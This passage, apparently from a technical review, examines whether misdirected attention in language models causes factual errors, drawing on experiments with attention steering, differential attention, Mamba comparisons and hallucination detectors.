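The strongest evidence that misplaced attention causes factual errors comes from raising attention to a document known to contain the answer. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct real questions from Google searches. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They used half of the 2,654 samples to find contextual heads, the heads that attended most to the answer document while the model was responding. They tested their interventions on the other half.

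They also compared attention in right and wrong answers, which most studies of hallucination detectors didn't do for an answer span. To exclude questions that were too hard for the model, they used only those it answered correctly when given only the answer document. The table gives the attention of the top contextual head.

| Response with 20 documents | Answer document | Other 19 documents together | Most-attended other document | Sink |
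|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.290 | 0.437 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| Wrong | 0.106 | 0.612 | 0.202 | 0.093 |

When only attention to the documents is counted, precision was 0.40 for right answers and 0.15 for wrong ones. Four other contextual heads showed the same pattern. This supports the second part of the leakage claim on factual questions. In the wrong answers, the other documents received 0.175 more attention, with 0.077 going to a single document and 0.098 spread over the remaining 18. But Zhu and colleagues averaged attention over the whole response, so some of the attention to a wrong document may have resulted from the model having already started to copy a wrong answer.

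They then used split softmax to change how much attention the top 20 contextual heads gave to the answer document. A response counted as correct if it exactly matched an accepted answer.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 documents, no change | 59.4% |
| 20 documents, attention to the answer document raised | 91.6% |
| 20 documents, attention to the answer document lowered | 32.0% |
| Answer document alone | 84.7% |
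| 19 documents without the answer | 27.6% |

At a more moderate setting, raising the attention of fewer than 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points, and raising the attention of 50 random heads lowered accuracy. The benefit therefore depended on heads that attend to the documents.

This experiment comes close to the ideal test of the third part of the claim because it changes only the attention weights, not the prompt or the model's parameters. It shows that more attention to the answer can correct many errors, but not that a lack of attention caused all of them. Accuracy rose to 91.6 percent, above the 84.7 percent that the model achieved with no other documents present, so the change must have corrected some errors that the model makes even without irrelevant documents for attention to leak onto.

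The setting that gave 91.6 percent was also extreme. With $r = 0.1$, a head that gives 0.106 of its attention to the answer document would give it 0.80, far more than the 0.29 typical of right answers. Setting $r = 0.6$ would raise that share to 0.26, which is closer to undoing the original shortfall. This setting also improved accuracy, though by less than the extreme one at its best. Both settings gave the model new information about which document contained the answer. That information would also correct the error if the model had misjudged which document was relevant for some other reason.

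### Steering without labels

In ordinary use, nobody has marked the answer document. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two vectors for each head, called focus directions, and added them to its queries and keys:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(Q+\alpha d_Q)(K+\alpha d_K)^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The vectors $d_Q$ and $d_K$ were trained to maximize attention to the relevant documents, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The vectors stay the same on new questions, so the head itself has to distinguish relevant from irrelevant text.

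Accuracy rose from 59.4 to 67.1 percent with 20 heads and a strength of $\alpha = 0.3$. This was the best result on the test questions among 49 combinations of strength and number of heads, though several others came within a percentage point. Reversing the directions at a strength of 0.2 lowered accuracy to 47.2 percent. Too strong a change also lowered accuracy, to 3.1 percent with 100 heads and $\alpha = 1$.

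The gain of 7.7 points reversed about 30 percent of the loss caused by the 19 extra documents. The answer document received more attention, and most of the increase came from the sink. Attention to the irrelevant documents stayed the same or rose slightly, so the gain did not come from reducing leakage. Stronger attention to the evidence therefore helps even when attention to irrelevant text does not fall.

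A related method changes how much attention the model gives to the source text relative to its own output. *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier based on the lookback ratio, the measure behind Lookback Lens. When the classifier flagged a stretch of text as a likely hallucination, the model rewrote it with altered attention scores. The classifier also determined which heads should attend more to the source and which less. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o judged free of hallucinations and the percentage of questions answered correctly.

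| Task | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B, edited | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-mini, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 21.4 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| XSum summaries | 49.0 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 52.3 |
| Natural Questions with documents | 71.2 | 73.2 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 83.8 | 86.8 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

As a control, Wang and colleagues made every head in Llama2-7B favor the source. This gave 53.9 percent on XSum and 71.7 percent on Natural Questions, so choosing a direction for each head accounted for about half of the gain on XSum and most of the gain on Natural Questions. A strong uniform change also made the summaries much worse, reducing a measure of overlap with the reference summaries from 0.168 to 0.062.

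The models always chose the most probable next token, so a second attempt without the edit would have produced the same text. The change in attention must therefore have caused the improvement. But the edit favored the whole source over the model's own words and gave extra weight to distant tokens. It didn't distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and for some heads it even reduced attention to the source. The gains fit the view that some heads neglect the source, but the experiment doesn't test whether attention leaks from the answer to other parts of the source. Using Lookback Lens to choose among candidate continuations had already produced similar gains on XSum and Natural Questions without changing attention.

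The Attention Replacement Technique, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, replaces uniform attention in early layers, which is closer to diffuse leakage. Uniform attention in an early head isn't necessarily a fault, since later heads may still select the answer. Replacing it also changes the vectors that every later layer receives. A rise in accuracy would therefore be evidence for leakage only if attention to the answer span also rose in the heads that read it, and if replacing non-uniform early attention patterns didn't improve accuracy similarly.

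## Comparisons of models built with different attention

Changing attention inside a trained model disturbs layers that learned to work with the original attention. Training a model with different attention from the start avoids this, but retraining also changes the other parameters, so a lower error rate may not be due to the attention.

### Differential attention

The best-known alternative is differential attention, which *Differential Transformer* introduced to cancel attention noise. Each head has two sets of queries and keys and computes a separate softmax map from each. It multiplies the second map by a factor $\lambda$, subtracts it from the first, and applies the result to one shared set of values:

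$$\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)-\lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)\right)V.$$

Each layer learns its own $\lambda$, which starts near 0.2 in the first layer and near 0.8 in the deepest ones. If both maps spread the same background attention over the text, the subtraction removes it. The table shows three invented cases with $\lambda = 0.8$, in which "Lando" is the answer.

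| Case | Map | Lando | Solo | card | game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared background | First | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Result | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival in the first map only | First | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Result | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival stronger in the second map | First | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
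| | Second | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Result | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a shared background, the head subtracts $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$ from every token's weight, and precision rises from 0.40 to 1. The remaining weights sum to only $1-\lambda = 0.20$, so the answer's weight has halved from 0.40 to 0.20. The head compensates by rescaling its output to a standard size.

The same subtraction doesn't remove a rival that only the first map picks out, so "Solo" keeps as much weight as "Lando". The second map would have to attend to the rival more than to the answer, and the formula doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a map. Still, there is some evidence that differential attention helps with competition. In the retrieval test with six city sentences and two cities in the question, the differential model scored 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for the ordinary transformer.

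### Scores on summaries and questions

*Differential Transformer* compared contextual hallucination in one ordinary and one differential model, each with about three billion parameters and trained on 350 billion tokens. The models wrote summaries for three datasets and answered questions about documents from three others, with 100 samples per dataset. GPT-4o, given a reference answer, judged whether each output was accurate and free of hallucinations.

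| Dataset | Task | Transformer, % accurate | Differential, % accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summaries of news articles | 44 | 53 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summaries of news articles | 32 | 41 |
| MultiNews | Summaries of several articles together | 42 | 61 |
| Qasper | Questions about one document | 28 | 39 |
| HotpotQA | Questions about several documents | 36 | 46 |
| 2WikiMQA | Questions about several documents | 29 | 36 |

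The differential model did better on all six datasets. With 100 samples per dataset, the standard error of each gap is about 7 percentage points, so only the MultiNews gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. Across all 600 samples, the ordinary model was accurate on 211 (35 percent) and the differential model on 276 (46 percent), a gap nearly four times its standard error. However, the comparison includes only one trained model of each kind, so it does not show how much the scores would vary between training runs with different random starts.

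The differential model failed on 324 samples and the ordinary one on 389, a net reduction of about a sixth. In the retrieval test, the differential model had given almost no attention to irrelevant sentences. If it gave irrelevant text equally little attention here, and leakage caused most contextual errors, then errors should have fallen much further. But *Differential Transformer* reports no attention measurements for summaries or document questions, so some leakage may have remained.

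If the leakage claim is right, we might also expect larger gains on questions with several documents, because those contexts contain more irrelevant text. The gains were 10 and 7 points on the two multi-document sets and 11 points on the single-document set. This is only weak evidence against the claim because there were so few samples.

### Lower loss on all kinds of text

The differential model was also a better language model in general. *Differential Transformer* compared models with 1.4 billion parameters, measuring loss separately on words that complete a phrase already seen in the context, which a model can predict by copying, and on all other words.

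| Model | Overall loss | Repeated phrases | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.087 | 0.898 | 3.272 |
| Transformer with half as many, wider heads | 3.088 | 0.899 | 3.273 |
| The same, with rescaled head outputs | 3.086 | 0.899 | 3.271 |
| Differential | 3.062 | 0.880 | 3.247 |
| Differential without rescaling | 3.122 | 0.911 | 3.309 |

With differential attention, the loss fell by 0.018 on repeated phrases and by 0.025 on other words. If differential attention helped only by finding stated information more precisely, we would expect most of the gain to be on repeated phrases. The comparison isn't decisive. The loss on repeated phrases was already low, so the drop there was proportionally larger (2.0 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for other words), and attention to the context also helps to predict words that don't repeat it. Still, the differential model evidently improved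 at more than copying.

According to fitted curves in *Differential Transformer*, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters has about the same loss as an ordinary model with 11 billion. A differential model trained on 160 billion tokens matches an ordinary one trained on 251 billion. A fair comparison of hallucination would therefore use an ordinary model that is larger or trained for longer, so that both have the same loss, but *Differential Transformer* does not include this comparison. If the differential model still made fewer contextual errors at equal loss, general quality could not be the reason.

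Across seven benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, the differential model's average was only 0.8 points higher than the ordinary model's without examples in the prompt and 1.6 points higher with five. The 11-point gain on summaries and document questions is much larger, which favors an effect specific to reading the context. But the differential model showed no consistent gain on BoolQ, one of the seven benchmarks, which asks yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage. It scored 60.1 percent against the ordinary model's 62.9 without examples, and 67.2 against 65.3 with five.

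In the last row of the table, the differential model without rescaling of head outputs did worse than an ordinary transformer. *Differential Transformer* attributes this to unstable training. Rescaling made no difference to the ordinary model, so the advantage comes from combining subtraction with rescaling rather than from subtraction alone. The largest attention score before softmax also differed, at 318 in the ordinary three-billion-parameter model and 39 in the differential one.

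### Rival explanations

In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) asked whether differential attention works by concentrating attention on relevant text. The original model's parameters were not public, so they trained their own model on a similar mix of data.

Their first result fits the noise-cancelling account. The two attention maps in a head were closely similar on most tokens but less so on the 5 percent with the highest weights. Subtracting one map from the other therefore cancels much of the background they share and leaves more of what differs between them.

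But the attention that remained was often less sparse than in an ordinary transformer. Except in the lowest layers, fewer of its weights were close to zero, and its entropy was higher. Many tokens received negative weights instead of zeros, and the relative size of these weights generally grew in later layers. A head that gives a token a weight of −0.05 still adds that token's value to the residual stream, but with the opposite sign. In sentences where the model had to work out who received something, for example, the head could use a negative weight to make the wrong person's name less likely, while an ordinary head can only give that name a small positive weight.

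Kong and colleagues proposed that the design succeeds because it allows negative attention weights, its heads duplicate one another less, and its training is smoother. The heads' attention patterns differed more from one another, and the heads shared the work more evenly. Neither happened in an ordinary transformer with fewer, wider heads. The differential model's loss also had fewer directions of negative curvature, which can hinder training, and most of this benefit disappeared when $\lambda$ was fixed during training.

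Any of the three could reduce errors without raising attention precision, though none of them rules out better precision. Kong and colleagues calculated the entropy from the absolute sizes of the weights over all tokens, so it can rise while the answer span's share also rises. Their finding still undermines the simpler claim that differential attention makes fewer mistakes because its attention is narrower.

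They also built DEX, a method that modifies trained models by subtracting a learned transformation of an attention head's output from that output. This leaves the ordinary softmax in place and produces no negative attention weights. The model is then trained a little further, which also adjusts the keys and values. With DEX, the average score of Llama-3.2-3B on eleven language tests rose from 60.2 to 64.2, compared with 61.9 for the best of the ordinary fine-tuning methods on the same data.

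This would suggest that cancelling noise in the attention map is not essential, but about nine tenths of the average gain came from two of the eleven tests, and scores on the other nine changed little on average. On one of the two, a two-choice test of what pronouns refer to, the score rose from 37.5 to 63.5. Several of the comparison models scored 36.5 on that test, and 36.5 and 63.5 add up to 100, so these models may have been giving the same answer to nearly every question.

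### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Cancellation works only while the two maps weight the background in the same way. In the first case of the four-token example, the first map and the scaled second map both give "card" a weight of 0.20, so the difference is 0. If a small change to the input raises the first weight to 0.22 and lowers the second to 0.18, the difference becomes 0.04, twice the change in the first map alone.

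*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula for this effect. Let $\rho$ be the sensitivity of the second map relative to the first. The sensitivity of the result is $1-\lambda\rho$ times that of the first map if the two maps change in the same direction, and $1+\lambda\rho$ times if they change in opposite directions. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and equally sensitive maps, these factors are 0.2 and 1.8.

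They tested this on image classifiers, using adversarial images, which have tiny changes chosen to cause a mistake. A one-layer differential model was easier to fool than an ordinary one. On a set of small photographs, the weakest attack succeeded 41 percent of the time when $\lambda$ started at 0.5, 85 percent when it started at the usual 0.8, and 42 percent when it started at 0.95. Deeper differential models resisted this weak attack better than ordinary models, apparently because each layer cancelled some of the disturbance, but stronger attacks defeated both kinds.

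These experiments give a reason to test differential language models on distractors written to mislead, because the sentences in the retrieval test were not chosen to make the two attention maps differ. The experiments don't show that such models hallucinate more when a prompt is misleading, since they involve no text or document questions.

### The second version

In January 2026, four researchers at Microsoft released a revised design, which Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Transformer V2*, described in a post while their experiments were still running. They made three main changes:

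- The model has twice as many query heads, and the two maps in each pair share the same keys and values. This lets it generate text as fast as an ordinary transformer with standard software.
- Each token and head gets its own $\lambda$, always between 0 and 1, instead of one value for the whole layer.
- The model no longer rescales each head's output.

Ye and colleagues made the last change, removing the rescaling, because rescaling magnified the output of diffuse attention and made large-scale training unstable. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens with unrelated values, the values largely cancel, and the output is about $1/\sqrt n$ of the size it would be if the head attended to one token. Rescaling restores the full size, which with 8,192 tokens means multiplying the output by about 90. In the first version, a head could therefore add a full-sized mixture of irrelevant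 content to the residual stream even when no token was relevant. Ye and colleagues' post doesn't discuss how this magnification affects factual errors.

In the second version, a head can also produce almost no output, because its two maps cancel if they are nearly the same and its $\lambda$ is close to 1. This makes an attention sink less necessary, and Ye and colleagues report that the design helps eliminate sinks. A fair comparison of attention precision would therefore have to exclude the sink from the ordinary model's total.

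The post describes models of the new design trained on trillions of tokens. Some were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and one was a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. After a trillion tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's. The new design also had a lower loss than an ordinary transformer with extra heads added to match its parameter count. The post includes no test of hallucination or factual accuracy, and it lists long-context benchmarks as later work. The results strengthen the case that differential attention improves language modeling, but they add nothing to the original evidence on errors.

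### Sharp attention and remaining errors

Before differential attention existed, researchers had tried to reduce errors by training models for sharper attention. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) simplified the problem to remembering a single bit. Each training text is a string of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a 0 or 1. After "read", the model must repeat the bit that followed the most recent "write". In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the right answer is 0.

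Small transformers were trained on strings of 256 instructions, about 80 percent of them "ignore", and then tested on two rarer kinds of string. Sparse strings were 98 percent "ignore", so the last "write" was often far back among irrelevant bits. Dense strings were only 10 percent "ignore", so the last "write" was usually close but had many earlier ones competing with it.

The transformers made occasional, unpredictable errors on both kinds. The number of errors varied considerably between training runs and between stages of the same run. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it had trained on a twentieth as many examples. A single attention head can in principle do the lookup, so the transformers' errors came from what they had learned.

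Liu and colleagues then added training penalties that favored sharper attention. This cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but no method they tried removed them all. The reduction is good evidence that overly soft attention causes some of the errors in this task, or at least that training for sharper attention prevents them, but the remaining errors need another explanation.

Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. One is the dilution of softmax attention over long inputs, which the dispersion theorem describes. The other is that a head can give all its attention to the wrong token. They proved that this can happen in a simplified one-layer model unless the head's parameters satisfy an exact condition. For example, a head that has to find the latest of several "write" instructions must balance each token's identity against its position, and a slight imbalance may lead it to an older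 "write", which sharpening can't correct.

Liu and colleagues hypothesized that large models sometimes contradict their context because of similar failures. Models with around ten billion parameters also made rare errors on a version of the task written in ordinary words, and these errors became more common as the text grew longer.

The flip-flop results also limit what we can expect from entmax. Vasylenko and colleagues' entmax models are better at long-context retrieval, but that doesn't mean contextual errors would fall to zero along with the attention weights.

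### Attention entropy and wrong answers without documents

A recent comparison seems to connect spread-out attention with hallucination even when the model has no document to read. In *S3*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from pairs of Qwen3 models, each with one model that answers directly and a thinking model that writes out long reasoning first. They split the difference between the two models' parameters into a part that lies along directions the direct model's parameter matrices already use and a part that lies outside them. Adding neither, either or both parts to the direct model gives four variants.

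The attention entropy measurements come from the last four layers of a four-billion-parameter model working on mathematics problems. The error measurements come from a 30-billion-parameter model answering SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without accompanying documents. The hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that the model answered wrongly.

| Variant | Attention entropy, 4B model | Hallucination rate, 30B model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
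|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside part added | 0.861 | 78.7% | 873 | 3,225 | 228 |
| Direct model | 0.873 | 80.4% | 826 | 3,384 | 116 |
| Both parts added (thinking model) | 0.878 | 80.4% | 847 | 3,466 | 13 |
| Inside part added | 0.886 | 81.3% | 682 | 2,969 | 675 |

Ma and colleagues point out that the hallucination rates of three of the variants are in the same order as their entropies. The entropies differ very little, ranging from the equivalent of attention spread evenly over 2.37 tokens to 2.43. The hallucination rates differ by at most 2.6 points, about three standard errors, and most neighboring variants are too close to tell apart. The thinking model doesn't fit the pattern, because it has a higher entropy than the direct model but the same hallucination rate.

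The order of the variants also depends on how one counts unattempted questions. The variant with the highest entropy answered 68.6 percent of all 4,326 questions incorrectly, the lowest share of any variant, while the one with the lowest entropy answered 74.5 percent incorrectly. The high-entropy variant gave fewer wrong answers because it attempted fewer questions, and it also gave the fewest right answers. The result therefore partly reflects how often each variant attempted an answer.

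The entropy and error figures come from different models doing different tasks, and the four variants differ throughout their parameters, including the feed-forward parts. The prompts contain no answer span, so even perfect measurements couldn't show that attention had leaked away from one. The result is weak evidence that entropy and hallucination are connected, and no evidence for the claim about leakage.

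### Models without attention

The most drastic comparison is between models with attention and models without it. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compares Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a family of state-space models. A state-space model reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size summary of it at each token. It has no softmax weights over earlier tokens, so softmax attention can't leak. Both families were trained on the same text and divide it into the same tokens, which allowed Sadi and colleagues to form five pairs, each matching a Pythia model with a Mamba model of similar size.

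The first test put 200 SimpleQA questions, without documents, to the largest pair, Pythia and Mamba models with 2.8 billion parameters each. Each model answered 3 correctly, and both gave a wrong answer to the same 182 questions. If softmax leakage had been the main cause of Pythia's 197 failures, Mamba should have avoided many of them. However, the questions were so hard for models of this size that neither may have learned the facts, in which case no change to attention could have helped.

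On an easier set of 111 facts, such as national capitals and chemical symbols, Mamba got more right than the other model at every size when given no supporting text, for example 103 against 95 at 2.8 billion parameters. The prompts were short and contained little irrelevant text, so attention leakage is unlikely to explain the difference. The two models also differed in their training settings and other parts of their design.

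Sadi and colleagues then placed a false version of each fact, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements in texts of 9 or 31 lines. Each false statement appeared in three positions at each length, making 666 prompts per model. Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood on 650 of them and Mamba-2.8B on 566. The table gives the percentages for the longer texts, leaving out the smallest pair of models, which often couldn't read the planted statement.

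| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated it | Mamba gave its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 94.6 | 50.8 | 20.1 |
| 1B / 790M | 97.3 | 70.9 | 21.0 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96.4 | 29.4 | 67.6 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95.5 | 76.3 | 21.6 |

The gap remained when Sadi and colleagues counted only facts that both models in a pair knew, so Mamba's greater knowledge doesn't explain it. But Mamba's rates rise and fall unevenly as model size increases, which suggests that the training run or some other feature of each model matters as well as the architecture. The 84-prompt difference at the largest size is statistically very clear, but it comes from only two trained models.

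Each prompt began with two worked examples that instructed the model to answer only from the text, so a model that names Sydney has followed the instruction and found the right line, even though its answer is false. Pythia should have repeated the planted statement less often if its attention had leaked seriously onto the other 30 lines. Attention made these errors more likely by focusing reliably on the statement, which is the opposite of what the leakage claim describes.

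Sadi and colleagues also planted true statements, which provides a small test of contextual hallucination. They counted only questions that a model couldn't answer without the text. In the 31-line texts, the four larger Pythia models together answered 195 of 198 such questions correctly, and the four Mamba models 68 of 85. Most of Mamba's failures came from its 370-million-parameter version, and the set of questions differed between models, so the totals are not a matched comparison. Still, they are no evidence that removing attention prevents contextual errors.

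Attention therefore seems to play a different role in each kind of error. For questions without documents, replacing it made little difference on the hard set, where missing knowledge is the more likely cause. With attention, a model usually finds the answer when a short text states it, but is also more likely to repeat something false that the text states. The differential model's results don't rule out that leakage causes some contextual errors in longer or more confusing documents, which the 31-line texts were too short and simple to test.

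## Errors when the answer is not in the context

When a question comes without a supporting document, the context has no answer span, so attention precision can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A multiple-choice question does contain the right option, but attending to that option doesn't give the model the information needed to identify it as correct.

In closed-book questions, the context doesn't contain the answer, so researchers measure attention to the words that determine it, usually a name. This changes the leakage claim, because the name doesn't state the answer and a short question has few other words to draw attention away from the name. Ignoring the attention sink, a one-token name whose attention score is 5 higher than that of each of 15 other tokens receives 0.91 of a head's attention, compared with 0.13 among a thousand tokens.

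### Attention to the constraints in a question

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) treated a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. For example, a request for a book that Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the dates. They tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on more than 40,000 prompts from ten datasets. At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token of the constraint. They then used logistic regression to predict from these weights whether the answer would be right.

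The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on questions with one constraint. The last three columns give the AUROC of predictions from attention, from the model's probability for its answer, and from the popularity of the person or thing named. Popularity is the number of site links on its page in Wikidata, a public database.

| Question | Right answers | Attention | Model's probability | Popularity |
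|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 18% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Founding year of a football team | 13% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Director of a film | 58% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Performer of a song | 22% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Location of a headquarters | 61% | 0.75 | 0.77 | – |
| Citizenship of a person | 63% | 0.71 | 0.51 | – |
| Mother tongue of a person | 48% | 0.98 | 0.89 | – |

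Across the three models, attention scored 0.70 to 0.98 on these questions and 0.63 to 0.84 on questions with two constraints. The model's own probability predicted better than attention in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and single-constraint dataset. Attention was better in six, all of them about citizenship or mother tongue. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also grouped the birth-year questions by how much the attention heads carried from the player's name to the last position, and errors were more common where the heads carried less.

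Low attention could cause the error, or it could be a sign that the model never learned the fact. In the usual account of factual recall, feed-forward layers add stored facts to the vector at a name, and attention then carries them to the last position. Suppose a head places 0.05 of its attention on a player's name. If the model has stored the player's birth year, and full attention to the name would add 6 to the right answer's logit, then raising the weight to 0.50 adds 2.7. If the model never learned the birth year, the extra attention doesn't help, because the vector at the name contains nothing that favors the right answer.

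Much of the evidence from *Attention Satisfies* is compatible with the model never having learned the fact, because attention heads may attend more to names the model has stored information about. A regression on attention weights predicted the popularity of basketball players it had not seen, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in every model. The models were more accurate on popular players, whose birth years probably appear more often in training text. The largest model answered 66 percent of the birth-year questions correctly, compared with 18 percent for the smallest. When only the larger of two models was right, it usually gave the name relatively more attention.

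Attention predicted errors better than popularity did, so it doesn't just reflect popularity, although the popularity measure, site links, is a crude estimate of how often a fact appears in training text. In the two smaller models, attention in the first half of the layers predicted errors nearly as well on most datasets as attention in all of them. The difference in attention therefore arises before the model writes a wrong answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't intervene on the attention, so their results can't show whether this difference causes the error or arises because the model lacks the fact.

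### Attention to names after training on new facts

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, reduced this ambiguity by testing facts they had taught the model themselves. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major subject. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. In four variants, the questions about one attribute instead concerned the 1,000 people the model had never encountered.

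The table gives accuracy on the test questions about each attribute.

| Attribute | Trained on known people | That attribute from unknown people |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Training on unfamiliar facts more than halved accuracy on facts the model had already seen. On real questions drawn from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9 percent to between 14.3 and 17.9 percent.

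Dang and colleagues also measured how strongly the position that produces the answer attends to the person's name, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28. Both accuracy and attention to names fell as the proportion of unfamiliar facts in the training questions rose.

Their proposed fix, KnownPatch, puts a small number of familiar facts at the end of training. They tested it in the worst case, where all the other training questions were about unknown people. When familiar facts made up 20 percent of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts, and attention to names increased. Mixing the same questions in random order worked less well, and even 5 percent at the end did much better than that.

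KnownPatch training didn't include the tested facts, so the model must still have stored many of the facts it had been getting wrong. In these cases, low attention to names therefore accompanied a failure to retrieve stored facts. Even the model trained on familiar facts missed 35 to 56 percent of the test facts, so some were probably never learned well. But that can't explain why accuracy fell after training on other people's biographies.

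KnownPatch changes parameters throughout the model, so the recovery doesn't show that attention to names caused the errors. In an experiment that bears more directly on attention, Dang and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to what they had been before. Accuracy then fell much less on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. But attention to names on the Wikidata questions fell further than it had without the penalty, so restored attention to names can't explain the improvement there. The penalty applied to the layers' outputs, which depend on values as well as attention weights, and this version was also trained for up to ten passes through the data instead of three. The experiment supports their view that changes in the attention layers contribute to the errors, but it is weak evidence that low attention to the name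 is the cause.

The errors also spread to questions with similar wording. Training on unfamiliar facts in one reasoning task reduced accuracy by an average of 18.8 percent on questions with nearly the same words and the same meaning, 16.6 percent on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and 6.7 percent on questions with the same meaning but different words. The model may have learned to produce an invented answer whenever a familiar phrase appears. A shift of attention from the name to that phrase could cause this, and so could changes in the feed-forward layers. Dang and colleagues infer that the lost attention went to the surrounding words, but some of it may have gone to the attention sink.

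### Other signals of closed-book errors

In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) expected a model to rely on a few words of the question when it answers correctly and on many when it answers incorrectly. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides the probability of the answer's first token among the words of the question. Unlike an attention weight, this attribution reflects every path through the model.

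One pair of questions to Falcon-40B matched the expectation. When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, the model answered "Robert the Bruce" instead of William Wallace, and the attribution spread over the whole question. The model correctly answered Malta when asked which Mediterranean island has the resort town of Sliema, and the attribution concentrated on "town" and "island". Even this example is a little odd, because "Sliema" is the word that identifies the island.

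The pattern was inconsistent across all the questions. Attributions for wrong answers were on average less spread out on three sets of questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces, but slightly more spread out on TriviaQA's general questions. Snyder and colleagues also trained detectors on several internal signals from six models. The table gives the range of AUROC over the 24 combinations of model and question set.

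| Signal at the first token of the answer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attribution to the words of the question | 0.34–0.68 |
| Output probabilities | 0.59–0.72 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.61–0.81 |
| Feed-forward activity in the last layer | 0.64–0.80 |

The attribution detector scored below 0.5 in 15 of the 24 combinations, so the spread of attribution was not a reliable sign of error. Attention was a better sign, but feed-forward activity was about as good as attention. A missing fact could affect both signals, so the success of an attention detector is no reason to think the error started in attention.

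RAUQ, the detector that Hajji and colleagues adapted, measures attention to the preceding token in a few heads. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The model wrote "falcon", but the right answer was gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 usually attended strongly to the preceding token, but its attention to that token dropped sharply at "falcon". When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged over all the heads in a layer, the difference in attention between right and wrong answers nearly disappeared. RAUQ therefore uses the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token.

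Each detector's score measures how much the quality of the remaining answers rises when a system discards those the detector rates least reliable. Discarding at random scores 0. Across twelve datasets, a version that used only attention in the selected heads averaged 0.144. The full method, which adds token probabilities and carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens, averaged 0.413. Replacing its attention weights with a gradient-based score lowered performance by only 0.4 percent, so the method doesn't depend on attention weights in particular.

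The preceding token is often neither the subject of the question nor evidence for the answer, so a drop in attention to it doesn't show attention leaking away from either. Vazhentsev and colleagues define the weight as the attention from a generated token to the one before it. If they measured it at the position of "falcon", the model had already selected that word, so the drop can't have caused the selection. They attribute the drop to a hallucinating model relying on general patterns of what usually comes next instead of the immediate context. A model that never learned what the king is holding would have little else to rely on.

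### Missing facts and rewarded guesses

The main alternative explanation for closed-book errors is that the model's training text contained the fact rarely or not at all. The higher accuracy on popular players and the larger models' advantage on less popular ones both support this. The attention-based Pythia and the attention-free Mamba also failed on nearly the same SimpleQA questions, as we should expect if neither had learned the facts.

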